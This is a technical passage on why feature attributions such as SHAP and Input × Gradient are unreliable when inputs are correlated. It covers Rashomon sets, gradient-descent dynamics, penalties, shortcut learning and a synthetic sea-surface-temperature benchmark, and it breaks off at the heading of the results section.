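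Some rival solutions are harder to exclude than a complete swap. An even split, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, differs from x₁ by half as much as x₂ does, so the gap per sample is a quarter as large and reaching a total of 3 takes 1,200 samples. Sharply curved effects need fewer samples, as the Hermite rule implies. At degree 5 and ρ = 0.99, about 61 are enough.

A target as noisy as the NAO requires more data. If x₁ explains a quarter of the variance of y, the gap per sample is (1 − ρ)/3. Telling apart two ocean regions that correlate at 0.99 would then take 900 samples, or 450 years of Novembers and Decembers. At a correlation of 0.9, it would take 90 samples, or 45 years. Both figures assume independent samples, but a November and the following December are probably not independent.

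The same estimate applies to two trained networks f and g. If one of them were correct, the average gap per sample would be the mean of (f(x) − g(x))² divided by 2σ². If their predictions typically differ by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1, it would take about 600 samples to reach a gap of 3. Neither network is exactly right in practice, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, but it can be computed from just the two sets of predictions and an estimate of the noise.

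### Weak and total non-identifiability

When ρ = 1, the competing functions agree on every input that can occur, so the gap is zero and no amount of data will separate x₁ from x₂. This is total non-identifiability. When ρ is below 1, the gap is positive and the functions can be distinguished in principle, but the number of samples required grows as 1/(1 − ρ). This is weak non-identifiability. At ρ = 0.999999 it takes three million samples, so for a climate record, weak non-identifiability is no different in practice from total non-identifiability.

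Total cases usually come from how someone assembled the inputs. A dataset may list a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, or a sum and all its parts. Gridded maps can contain cells interpolated from their neighbours. Two ocean cells that can warm separately are a weak case. If there are more samples than features, an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix that is zero up to rounding suggests a total case, and one that settles at a small positive value as samples accumulate suggests a weak one.

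The small positive value can still mislead. Suppose two instruments measure the same temperature, and their readings correlate at 0.99 rather than 1 only because each adds its own error. More data will determine the two weights more precisely, but the weights will reflect which instrument is more accurate, since temperature is the only driver.

A feature ranking can be unstable even when the weights are identifiable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that rankings of correlated features are unstable by mathematical necessity, not because there is too little data. Their proof assumes that some good models rank the features in opposite orders. If two features have identical roles, either is equally likely to rank higher after retraining.

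In least squares, the argument about data holds only for features with equal effects. If both true weights are 0.5, each new dataset is equally likely to rank either feature first, at any sample size. But the difference between the two fitted weights shrinks as the sample grows, so the attributions converge even though the order keeps flipping. At ρ = 0.99 and σ² = 1, the standard error of this difference falls from 0.45 with 1,000 samples to 0.045 with 100,000. If the true weights are (1, 0), the order also settles. It is wrong in about 11% of datasets with 300 samples and about 1% with 1,000.

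### Noise-free targets and short records

When σ² = 0, the formula gives a variance of zero at any correlation below 1. This is correct for linear functions, because two samples determine two weights exactly, even at ρ = 0.999, as long as one sample's inputs are not a multiple of the other's.

Neural networks are flexible enough that many of them can pass through every training point exactly and still differ elsewhere. The variance formula does not describe these differences. Correlation matters because it leaves large regions of the input space empty. At ρ = 0.99, only about one sample in 2,500 has x₁ and x₂ more than half a standard deviation apart. A training set of 1,000 will probably contain no such samples, but interventional SHAP evaluates the network at such points.

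For example, in the experiment by Laberge and colleagues with four Gaussian features, the formula would give a standard error of about 0.005 for a linear effect. But which feature mattered more still varied between their networks, probably because the networks fitted the target imperfectly.

The formula also fails when there are fewer samples (n) than features (D), because XᵀX then has no inverse. The weights can change along at least D − n directions without changing any training prediction, whether or not the target is noisy. On the training data, this is indistinguishable from total non-identifiability, but new samples can remove some of these directions.

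Correlation helps prediction here. If the 91,800 inputs of the NAO network varied independently, 168 samples would cover about 0.2% of the directions, and the network could hardly learn a signal spread evenly over all of them. Suppose instead that ten patterns account for nearly all the variation in the maps. A linear model could then estimate ten numbers from 168 samples with an excess error of about 6% of the noise variance, which is low enough for useful forecasts. But ten numbers cannot determine 91,800 weights, so the fitted weights also depend on the training procedure.

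### Noise as a separate cause

Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise in the world. She distinguishes noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the label follows from the image. She says the effect may not exist to the same extent for the second kind. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, no complex method improved on logistic regression.

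*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues for this in four steps. Noise in the labels raises the variance of the loss. Higher variance widens the possible difference between training and test performance, by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The analyst sees poor validation scores and switches to a simpler class of models. In that class, near-equivalent models make up a larger share of the models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) offers this as one theory of why the effect is so common.

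The Rashomon ratio can rise because the class of models has shrunk. Semenova and colleagues prove, for example, that adding independent noise to the inputs of a ridge regression raises the ratio. The noise acts like a stronger penalty, which makes the ellipsoid of near-equivalent weights smaller, and the ratio rises only because the space of models under consideration shrinks even faster.

Semenova and colleagues' experiment on label noise gives more direct evidence. They randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 classification datasets and counted every near-equivalent sparse decision tree of depth four. They repeated this for 25 random draws at each noise level. On average, adding noise increased the number of trees and the number of distinct sets of predictions. For most datasets, the predictions also became more diverse. Noise caused these changes, since the features, and so their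 correlations, stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the link is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds.

Part of the increase follows from arithmetic. If a model errs on a share q of clean cases, flipping each label with probability p changes its expected error to q(1 − 2p) + p. The difference in expected error between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.25, a model that was four percentage points worse than the best becomes two points worse, so it now falls within a tolerance of three points.

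Under squared error, additive noise raises the expected loss of every function by the same σ², so the differences in expected loss stay the same. However, the noise affects how small a difference can be detected with n samples. For two features, the weights that cannot be rejected at the usual 5% level approximately satisfy δᵀΣδ ≤ 6σ²/n, which makes ε = 6σ²/n a reasoned choice of tolerance. These weights form an ellipsoid whose size depends on the noise and sample size, and whose elongation depends on the correlation between the features.

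In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 samples. They kept the noise variance fixed and varied the number of features, their correlation, and the number of nonlinear and interaction terms. They then checked whether SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction, recovered the direction and relative importance of the true effects. Correlation reduced agreement with the true effects the most, and the other properties had little practical effect.

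Noise limits how well any function can predict, so a poor best score suggests that noise is present. Correlation doesn't limit the score in this way and has to be found by examining the inputs. A noise-free problem with duplicated inputs still has infinitely many perfect solutions, so Rudin's account cannot cover every case. A larger set of solutions also doesn't necessarily produce more varied explanations. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that pools of networks with more near-equivalent members did not necessarily agree less in their attributions.

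### Experiments on training size

Poiret and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how explanations converge as the training set grows. They used five public datasets with 100 to 18,876 records and 7 to 30 features. From 17 types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, they kept the three best for each dataset and also combined them into an ensemble. They trained these models and the ensemble on subsets that doubled in size from 16 samples, with tenfold cross-validation at each size, and computed SHAP values on a fixed test set.

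They measured how well a model's explanations agreed across the ten folds, and how close each model's explanation came to a consensus, defined as the average explanation of all the models at the largest sample size. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with sample size.

| Dataset | Agreement across folds | Closeness to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
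| Diabetes | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| German credit | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Student | 0.30 | −0.10 |

With fewer than 128 training samples, explanations varied widely. For three datasets, they then moved towards the consensus as the training set grew. No model predicted German credit well, and on the student data the explanations agreed almost from the start. For agreement across folds, only the Compas result remains significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

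The design favours convergence. The consensus is an average taken at the largest training size, so the explanations at that size are bound to lie fairly close to it. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their samples, so comparing folds understates how much the explanations would change with a fresh sample. Agreement is also not always a good sign, since in some cases the models agreed at very small sizes while predicting poorly, then diverged, and agreed again at larger sizes.

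The figure of 128 samples should not serve as a general threshold, because Poiret and colleagues did not vary the correlation between features or test neural networks. If 128 samples were enough for uncorrelated features in a linear model, the VIF implies that about 6,400 would be needed at ρ = 0.99.

Later work has added little on this point. In their review of related work, Apicella and colleagues cite only Poiret and colleagues for the effect of dataset size on explanations within a Rashomon set. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) increased the dataset from 1,000 to 32,000 samples and compared SHAP with a second method based on perturbing the inputs. Their explanations tended to become more similar (R² = 0.58), but the researchers judged the evidence insufficient. The study also compared the two methods on the same model, so it does not measure how much explanations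 differ between models. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that models trained on labels alone made identical predictions more often as datasets grew, but models can agree on predictions with much less data than they need to agree on explanations.

Wang and colleagues varied both the training size and the model settings to produce models of different accuracy. A score from 0 to 1 for how often SHAP recovered the true direction of an effect rose by about 0.10 with each gain of five percentage points in accuracy. This supports the idea that more data help, but the design does not separate the effect of training size from that of the settings. For networks with strongly correlated spatial inputs, the most relevant test is by Krell and colleagues, who used 1,000 to 1,000,000 training samples.

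### Data that break the correlation

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the standard error of a weight only as 1/√n, and if the inputs are perfectly collinear, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. It also cannot reveal an unmeasured variable. If such a variable drives y and correlates with x₁, the weight on x₁ will converge to a precise, nonzero value even if x₁ has no effect on y.

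Samples in which x₁ and x₂ differ widely provide far more evidence. Each sample contributes (x₁ − x₂)²/(2σ²) to the expected gap between the two hypotheses. With σ² = 1, this contribution averages 0.01 when ρ = 0.99 and 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated, so ten uncorrelated samples add as much evidence as 1,000 samples at ρ = 0.99. An experimenter who can set x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2 gets an expected gap of 8 from a single trial.

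Researchers who cannot experiment can look for times or places where the inputs differed. For the NAO, the most useful years are those in which the Indian Ocean was unusual and the Pacific was not. At ρ = 0.99, a sample with x₁ one standard deviation above normal and x₂ at its normal value contributes as much to telling the solutions apart as 50 typical samples. A record may contain few such samples, and an average over all years hides this, so it is worth adding up each sample's contribution.

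Such samples are also useful for testing. *Machine Learning from Explanations* added spurious features to the training data and then tested the models on data without them. A model that relies on the spurious features fails that test.

The relation between inputs and target must be the same in the new data. A different season or region may break the correlation but also change the physics, and either change could then explain a poor score. A simulation avoids this problem, though only for the physics it simulates. For example, Hui and colleagues could change the southeastern Pacific lobe of their pattern without changing the rest.

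## Which solution a training run arrives at

When several solutions fit the data, the training procedure determines which one a run reaches, and part of that procedure is random. The software release *ekrell/geoscience-attribution-benchmarks* contains scripts that retrain a network, changing only the seed for its initial weights. According to its description, the resulting explanations can be very different. For linear functions, we can follow step by step how much of the initial weights remains after training.

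### Slow learning along flat directions

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a linear function and squared error, one step is

w ← w − ηΣ(w − w*)

where η is the learning rate, which here absorbs a factor of 2. Along the i-th eigenvector of Σ, multiplying by Σ just means multiplying by λᵢ. Each step therefore shrinks the error in that direction by a factor of 1 − ηλᵢ, and after t steps a share (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of the initial error is left.

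With y = x₁ again, ρ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the error in the sum of the two weights (λ = 1.99) halves about every 3 steps. The error in their difference (λ = 0.01) takes about 690 steps to halve. The table shows two runs on the same data. Run A starts at (0.25, −0.25) and run B at (−0.25, 0.25), so their initial differences w₁ − w₂ are 0.5 and −0.5.

| Steps | Run A: weights | Run A: R² | Run B: weights | Run B: R² |
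|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.75, 0.24) | 0.999 | (0.26, 0.73) | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.9998 | (0.72, 0.28) | 0.9985 |
| 5,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.0000 | (0.99, 0.01) | 1.0000 |

After 20 steps, both runs predict very well, but run B has about three quarters of its weight on the feature that plays no role. After 1,000 steps, both have an R² above 0.998, and run B still gives x₂ three times as much weight as run A. The two runs reach similar weights only after several thousand steps, and at ρ = 0.999 they would need ten times as many. People often stop training much earlier, when the error on held-out data stops improving.

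*Accelerated Dual Learning by Homotopic Initialization* (2017) describes early stopping as reasonable under the assumption that input patterns with little variance also correlate little with the target. This assumption holds in the example, where x₁ − x₂ has a correlation of 0.07 with y, so neglecting x₁ − x₂ barely reduces predictive accuracy. But x₁ is half the sum of the two features plus half their difference, so a correct explanation needs the difference as much as the sum.

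Averaging over seeds doesn't solve this. If the initial weights average zero, the average result after 1,000 steps is (0.82, 0.18), because training has covered only 63% of the distance along the flat direction. Single runs that start from very small weights also all end near (0.82, 0.18) after 1,000 steps, or near (0.55, 0.45) after 100. The explanations hardly vary between runs of the same length, although they give x₂ up to nearly half of the credit.

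A seed usually also fixes the order of the training samples and which units dropout switches off, and Apicella and colleagues measured these effects separately from that of the initial weights. For a linear function with a noisy target, sample order adds a random error to the weights at each step on a batch of b samples, and the shrinking removes part of it. The two balance when the variance along each eigenvector is about ησ²/(2b). With η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and batches of 32, the weights fluctuate by about 0.04, much less than the difference between runs A and B that remains from their initial weights after 1,000 steps.

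Changing the optimiser can remove the slow phase. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a two-weight problem where test performance plateaus if the initial weights are large. The length of the plateau in steps is roughly the condition number of the covariance matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Small initial weights shorten the plateau considerably, and the paper's modified gradient descent reaches perfect test performance after a few iterations.

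### Weights that never change

When there are fewer samples than features, part of the initial weights remains however long training lasts. The gradient of a linear function's loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its prediction error. Gradient descent can only add combinations of these inputs to the weights, so it never changes the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all of them. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) calls the set of these perpendicular directions the frozen subspace.

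The smallest example has one sample, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so run A ends at (0.75, 0.25) and run B at (0.25, 0.75). Both fit the sample perfectly, so more steps don't change the weights. A run that starts from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), the shortest weight vector that fits.

A linear model with the NAO network's 91,800 inputs and 168 samples would keep at least 99.8% of the variance of its initial weights. Its Gradient heatmap would show the learned pattern plus speckle from the random initial weights. Input × Gradient would show the speckle too, but on a training map the speckle's values would add up to exactly zero, because the part of the weights that training leaves unchanged is perpendicular to the map. The speckle can therefore make single cells bright without affecting the prediction for that map.

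The frozen weights can also increase the error on new maps. *Minnorm training* (2018) reports that the test error of such underdetermined networks grows with the size of their initial weights. Its algorithm shrinks the weights in the frozen directions, after which the test error no longer depends on the initial size.

A fully connected first layer trained with plain gradient descent has the same frozen directions, because its gradients are also combinations of training inputs. The NAO network is less affected because a convolutional layer applies a small set of weights at every position on the map, so even 168 samples contain many different patches to learn them from.

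### How penalties change the result

A penalty C·wᵀw on the squared weights, which many people apply in the form of weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. Along the i-th eigenvector, the solution is then λᵢ/(λᵢ + C) times its unpenalised value, and each step shrinks the remaining error by a factor of 1 − η(λᵢ + C). The data determine the result in directions where λᵢ is much larger than C, and the penalty determines it where λᵢ is much smaller. For y = x₁ and ρ = 0.99, this gives:

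| Penalty C | Weights that every run approaches | Gap between runs left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 37% |
| 0.001 | (0.95, 0.05) | 33% |
| 0.01 | (0.75, 0.25) | 14% |
| 0.1 | (0.52, 0.43) | 0.002% |

With a penalty of 0.1, all runs have practically the same weights after 1,000 steps and explain 99.4% of the variance. But in every run, almost half of the effect is attributed to x₂, which plays no role. A stronger penalty makes the weights more similar across runs but moves them further from their true values.

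The penalty would cause much less error if the target were 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, because every run would approach (0.48, 0.48), close to the true weights of (0.5, 0.5). A squared penalty therefore acts like a prior belief that correlated features share an effect.

Choosing the penalty by test error doesn't avoid the problem when the target is noisy. Suppose y is x₁ plus noise with variance σ² = 1, and there are 100 samples. The expected test error is lowest when C = σ²/(n·aᵢ²), where aᵢ is the component of the true weights along the i-th eigenvector. Here aᵢ² is 0.5 in both directions, so the best penalty is C = 0.02. The fitted weights then average (0.66, 0.33) over many datasets. This penalty improves prediction by cutting the random error along the flat direction to a third, but it also moves a third of the weight to the wrong feature.

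Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for ridge regression with many features. They measure how much the model learns from a spurious feature correlated with the predictive one. The penalty that minimizes test loss lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model learn more from the spurious feature.

The Lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead, which is why it drops features. In the noise-free example, a penalty of 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|) gives weights of (0.95, 0), which correctly credits x₁. With noise, the penalty keeps whichever feature correlates better with the target in the dataset. At σ² = 1, that is x₂ in about 11% of datasets of 300 samples. In those datasets, a penalty strong enough to leave only one feature assigns all the credit to x₂, whatever the seed.

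If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the absolute-value penalty is the same however a positive weight is divided between them, so the split depends on the initial weights. The squared penalty divides the weight evenly.

In networks with several layers, weight decay can act like either penalty. Suppose each input xⱼ passes through its own two weights, aⱼ and bⱼ, so that its total weight is wⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. The smallest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² that gives this product is 2|wⱼ|, so a squared penalty on the individual weights acts as an absolute-value penalty on the total weights. In a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer and one output, the smallest penalty for a given w is twice the length of the vector w, which favours sharing weight between correlated inputs. Two networks trained with the same weight decay can therefore split the credit between correlated inputs differently if their layers are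 connected differently.

### Agreement is not correctness

The spread of explanations across seeds measures only how much the result depends on what the seed changes. All runs share the same data, architecture, input scaling and penalty, so any error from these is the same in every run. A low spread is therefore not evidence that the explanation identifies the true driver.

Sampling error is the simplest case. With 1,000 samples, ρ = 0.99 and σ² = 1, least-squares estimates of each weight are typically off by 0.22. Runs that train to the end on the same 1,000 samples all reach the same wrong weights, so there is no spread between them, and detecting the error would require a new sample.

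The units of the inputs can have the same effect. In the toy example with x₂ = 2x₁ and the target 0.25x₁, gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input, so it always reaches (0.05, 0.10). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the Input × Gradient values are 0.1 and 0.4. Every run gives x₂ four fifths of the credit only because its numbers are larger. Dividing both inputs by their standard deviations before training would make every run split the credit equally, which would also be wrong.

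A high spread across runs is more informative than a low one, because when accurate explanations contradict each other, at least some of them must identify the wrong driver.

### Simple cues

Different image classifiers can also rely on the same wrong feature, but they have to compute it from the pixels. Researchers call a feature computed this way a cue, or a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not essential to the task.

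Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several cues predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. A cue was simpler if its decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces. One threshold on the simplest cue separated the two classes, while the classes alternated in five bands along each of the others. Trained networks relied only on the simplest cue. Randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance, and randomising all the others had no effect.

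They found the same with pictures that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In a further experiment, noise limited the simple cue to 95% accuracy while each of the complex cues allowed 100%, but the networks still used only the simple one. They had settled on a function that predicted noticeably worse than others available to them, rather than on one of several nearly equivalent solutions.

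A model that combined independently trained networks still ignored all the complex cues, because every network in it had ignored them. Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple cue in this way, though only for a particular dataset and a small number of large training steps.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) asked which of several equally predictive cues networks use. They trained networks on images of simple objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always changed together, so that each cue alone determined the label. They then tested the networks on images with all combinations of the cues. The experiment covered three architectures, with ten random initialisations each.

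All three architectures preferred colour, classifying by it nearly 100% of the time. Two of them followed the other cues no more often than chance, while the third also learned some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but the preference was weaker, and none of these cues fully explained their accuracy.

Solutions that use the other cues exist. Scimeca and colleagues found them by training networks on images in which only one cue matched the label. They also connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a path of weights with almost no loss on the ambiguous data, and networks along most of that path relied on colour. They attribute the preference for colour to its lower complexity. A network needed about 1,200 weights to learn the colour labels, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, while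 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more weight settings compute simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple function.

Agreement between the runs does not show that they are correct. If orientation were the true driver, all the runs would still point to colour, and comparing seeds or even architectures would reveal almost no spread. Only the images that broke the correlation between colour and orientation showed what the networks had learned.

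Newer work shows that the preference depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A description consists of the model, which takes K bits, and the corrections to its predictions, which take d bits per sample. A complex cue gives a shorter description than a simple one once the number of samples exceeds

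N = (K_complex − K_simple) / (d_simple − d_complex)

A cue that requires 1,000 more bits than a simpler one but saves 0.1 bits per sample becomes worthwhile at 10,000 samples. If both cues predict equally well, the saving is zero and the training run never switches to the more complex cue.

They tested this on handwritten digits, with networks trained to tell small digits from large ones. The shape of the digit determined the label, and a colour and a watermark also predicted it. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their configurations. In one set-up, networks trained on more data switched from colour to shape. In another, they switched from shape to the watermark, so more data moved them away from the feature that determined the label. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a single type of cue, but the trained networks switched gradually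 and used a mixture of cues on the way. The theory also suggests that the networks of Shah and colleagues might have stopped using their noisy simple cue with enough data.

The architecture also affects which solution training reaches. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar combined pictures of digits and photographs and changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Networks with standard ReLU units were prone to the shortcut, but learned activation functions could steer training towards either half of the picture. The paper concludes that gradient descent does not make simplicity bias inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the original pictures, treated the top ranks as the most important features, and reports finding networks that use the photograph.

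Training history can also determine which solution a network reaches. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that networks relied less on a shortcut, or took it up later, if it had predicted the label poorly early in training. Blurring or otherwise degrading the shortcut did not have this effect if it still predicted the label. The benefit disappeared quickly once the shortcut became reliable again in later training data.

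### Wide and deep networks

The linear calculation also applies to very wide networks, with the neural tangent kernel in place of Σ. This matrix has one entry for each pair of training samples, which measures how much a training step on one sample changes the prediction for the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training. If the network's initial output is zero, the prediction error along the kernel's i-th eigenvector shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt), the continuous-time version of (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ. For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the products xᵀx′ of pairs of inputs, so its nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to those of the input covariance matrix.

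Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use this to explain why networks learn shortcuts first. If most training samples share a shortcut, it corresponds to a large eigenvalue. In their experiments with small convolutional networks, for instance, the components with the largest eigenvalues highlighted the background of bird photographs.

They also show that the imbalance can persist after training ends. Suppose the samples form groups at distance 1 from the origin, in perpendicular directions, with a variance of 0.5 inside the groups. By their formula, a linear network fitted with squared error gives a weight of 0.47 to the direction of a group with 45% of the samples, and 0.09 to that of a group with 5%. With no variance inside the groups, both weights would be 1.

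Depth changes the picture in a way that the kernel does not capture. Return to the network in which each input has its own chain of weights, and let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁ and y = x₁. With one weight per input, gradient descent preserves the difference between the two weights, so a start at (0.02, 0.01) ends at (0.505, 0.495). With two equal weights in each chain, the total weight wⱼ grows at a rate proportional to wⱼ itself. The ratio of the two totals then stays constant, and the same start ends at (0.67, 0.33). With three, the rate is proportional to wⱼ^(4/3), and the run ends at (0.88, 0.12). A small accident of the seed thus becomes a large difference in the explanation. (These figures are for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps.)

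In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how long real deep networks retain a trace of their initial weights. They trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of the initial weights by a factor of 25. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left this gap almost unchanged.

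Other training choices reduced or removed the gap. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, reduced it to 4.3 percentage points. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed it and reached 94.2% accuracy. Weight decay had a large effect only when the product of the penalty, learning rate and number of steps was well above 1. The gap was 17.4 points when this product was 0.94 and below 1 point when it was 4.7.

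These results concern accuracy, not explanations, and networks that all reach 94% accuracy can still rely on different inputs. Das and colleagues averaged over ten seeds at each size of the initial weights, so their measure leaves out differences between seeds. They studied one type of network on one dataset, and they present their formulas for the rate of forgetting as organising principles rather than theorems for such networks.

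The linear account does not fully apply to deep networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a theoretical analysis in which ReLU networks inevitably favour easily available features, while linear models do not. A linear model reaches the best weights whatever the units of its inputs, if it has enough varied data and trains to the end. The toy example showed a preference for larger numbers only because x₂ was an exact multiple of x₁. In a ReLU network, a similar preference may remain even when the data distinguish the features.

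The loss of a deep network also has many flat directions of its own. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient lies mostly in a small subspace of steep directions. But moving along some of the flat directions doesn't change the network's function, so it doesn't change the explanations either. When the data determine a linear model's weights, longer training brings runs from all seeds closer to the same solution, but two deep networks can stay in separate regions of near-equivalent solutions.

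## A controlled test on synthetic sea surface temperatures

The linear calculations predict that as inputs become more correlated, equally skilful networks can rely on increasingly different inputs. Krell and colleagues tested this with 360 networks trained on artificial maps of sea surface temperature. They wrote the function that produced the target, so they could compare each heatmap with the true attributions as well as with other networks' heatmaps.

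### A benchmark with known attributions

The test builds on a benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues, who generated a million maps of temperature anomalies, or departures from the seasonal norm, on 458 ocean cells. The maps were random, but the correlations between cells matched those in monthly observations. The target was a sum of separate effects, one for each cell:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

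Each local function Cᵢ depends only on the anomaly xᵢ in its own cell and equals zero when that anomaly is zero. The true attribution of cell i is therefore exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), its contribution to the target relative to a map without anomalies. No term combines two cells, so there is no joint effect to divide between them.

A local function has six straight pieces that meet at five break points, one of them at zero. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the slopes at random but gave them the same spatial correlations as the temperatures, so neighbouring cells have similar effects. Warm and cold anomalies can have effects of different strengths, as El Niño and La Niña do outside the tropics.

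They trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They scored each heatmap by its correlation with the true map across all cells. Input × Gradient averaged about 0.8 for the network and 0.55 for the regression. The Gradient method averaged almost zero because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

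Two other methods also averaged about 0.8. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input by its average gradient along a straight path from the zero map to the actual map. Occlusion-1 sets one cell to zero and records how much the prediction changes. If the network had computed the generating function exactly, both methods would have returned Cᵢ(xᵢ) for every cell and scored 1. Their lower scores must therefore come from the network, which predicted almost perfectly but computed a somewhat different function of the individual cells. The inputs in this test had the correlations of the real ocean, before they were strengthened.

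Input × Gradient can give the wrong attribution even for a perfect network. If a local function is 0 at x = 0, with slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, its value at x = 2 is 4, but Input × Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6.

### Raising the correlation

Krell and colleagues used a similar grid of 18 × 32 cells, 460 of them ocean. They started from the observed correlation matrix and strengthened it in nine steps. Each step mixes the previous matrix with J, a matrix of ones, which represents complete correlation between all cells:

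Σᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)Σᵢ₋₁ + wᵢJ

The weight wᵢ rises from 0.1 in the first step to 0.9 in the last. This gives nine matrices, Σ₀ to Σ₈, so the sixth is Σ₅.

The effect on the flat directions is easy to calculate. For a linear function, changing the weights by δ raises the loss by δᵀΣδ. If the change only moves weight between cells, the entries of δ add up to zero, so δᵀJδ, the square of that sum, is also zero. Each step therefore multiplies the increase in loss from such a change by 1 − wᵢ. Krell and colleagues don't report these increases, but the values in the table follow from their formula.

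| Matrix | Weight w | Cost of a zero-sum change, relative to observed correlations | Correlation of two initially uncorrelated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₀ | 0.1 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Σ₁ | 0.2 | 72% | 0.28 |
| Σ₂ | 0.3 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Σ₃ | 0.4 | 30% | 0.70 |
| Σ₄ | 0.5 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Σ₅ | 0.6 | 6% | 0.94 |
| Σ₆ | 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.98 |
| Σ₇ | 0.8 | 0.36% | 0.996 |
| Σ₈ | 0.9 | 0.036% | 0.9996 |

In the zero-sum directions, the ellipsoid of near-equivalent solutions extends about 4 times as far at Σ₅ as with the observed correlations, and about 52 times as far at Σ₈. These figures assume the code follows the published formula. If it applied each mixing weight to the observed matrix instead of the previous matrix, moving in these directions at Σ₈ would raise the loss 10% as much as with the observed correlations. The local functions also have bends, which are harder to exchange between cells than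 straight lines. By the Hermite rule, the degree-5 components of two initially uncorrelated cells have a correlation of only 0.73 at Σ₅.

A map drawn from one of these matrices is equivalent to a uniform warming or cooling plus a weakened ordinary map. The weakened map has a standard deviation of 0.25 at Σ₅ and 0.02 at Σ₈, while the total anomaly in each cell always has a standard deviation of 1. A network can therefore predict well from the average temperature alone. If a linear target varies as much with uniform warming or cooling as with an ordinary map when both have full strength, a network that uses only the average would leave 6% of the target's variance unexplained at Σ₅ and 0.04% at Σ₈.

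This procedure raises all correlations together, which weakens negative ones before making them positive. A correlation of −0.5, for example, becomes −0.35 at Σ₀ and 0.24 at Σ₂. Krell and colleagues checked that the absolute correlations still increased overall.

For each matrix, they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps and set aside 10% of each for validation. They then trained ten networks per dataset, which differed only in the seed for the initial weights. Nine matrices and four dataset sizes gave 360 networks in total. All had the six-layer architecture of the earlier benchmark, with 460 inputs and about 411,000 trainable parameters.

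They explained 100 training maps and 100 validation maps for each network, using Gradient, Input × Gradient and SHAP. SHAP needed 10,000 evaluations of the network per map, because with 5,000 its values still changed when they repeated the calculation. They also tried LIME but dropped it because its heatmaps barely agreed with the truth.

### What happened as the correlation rose

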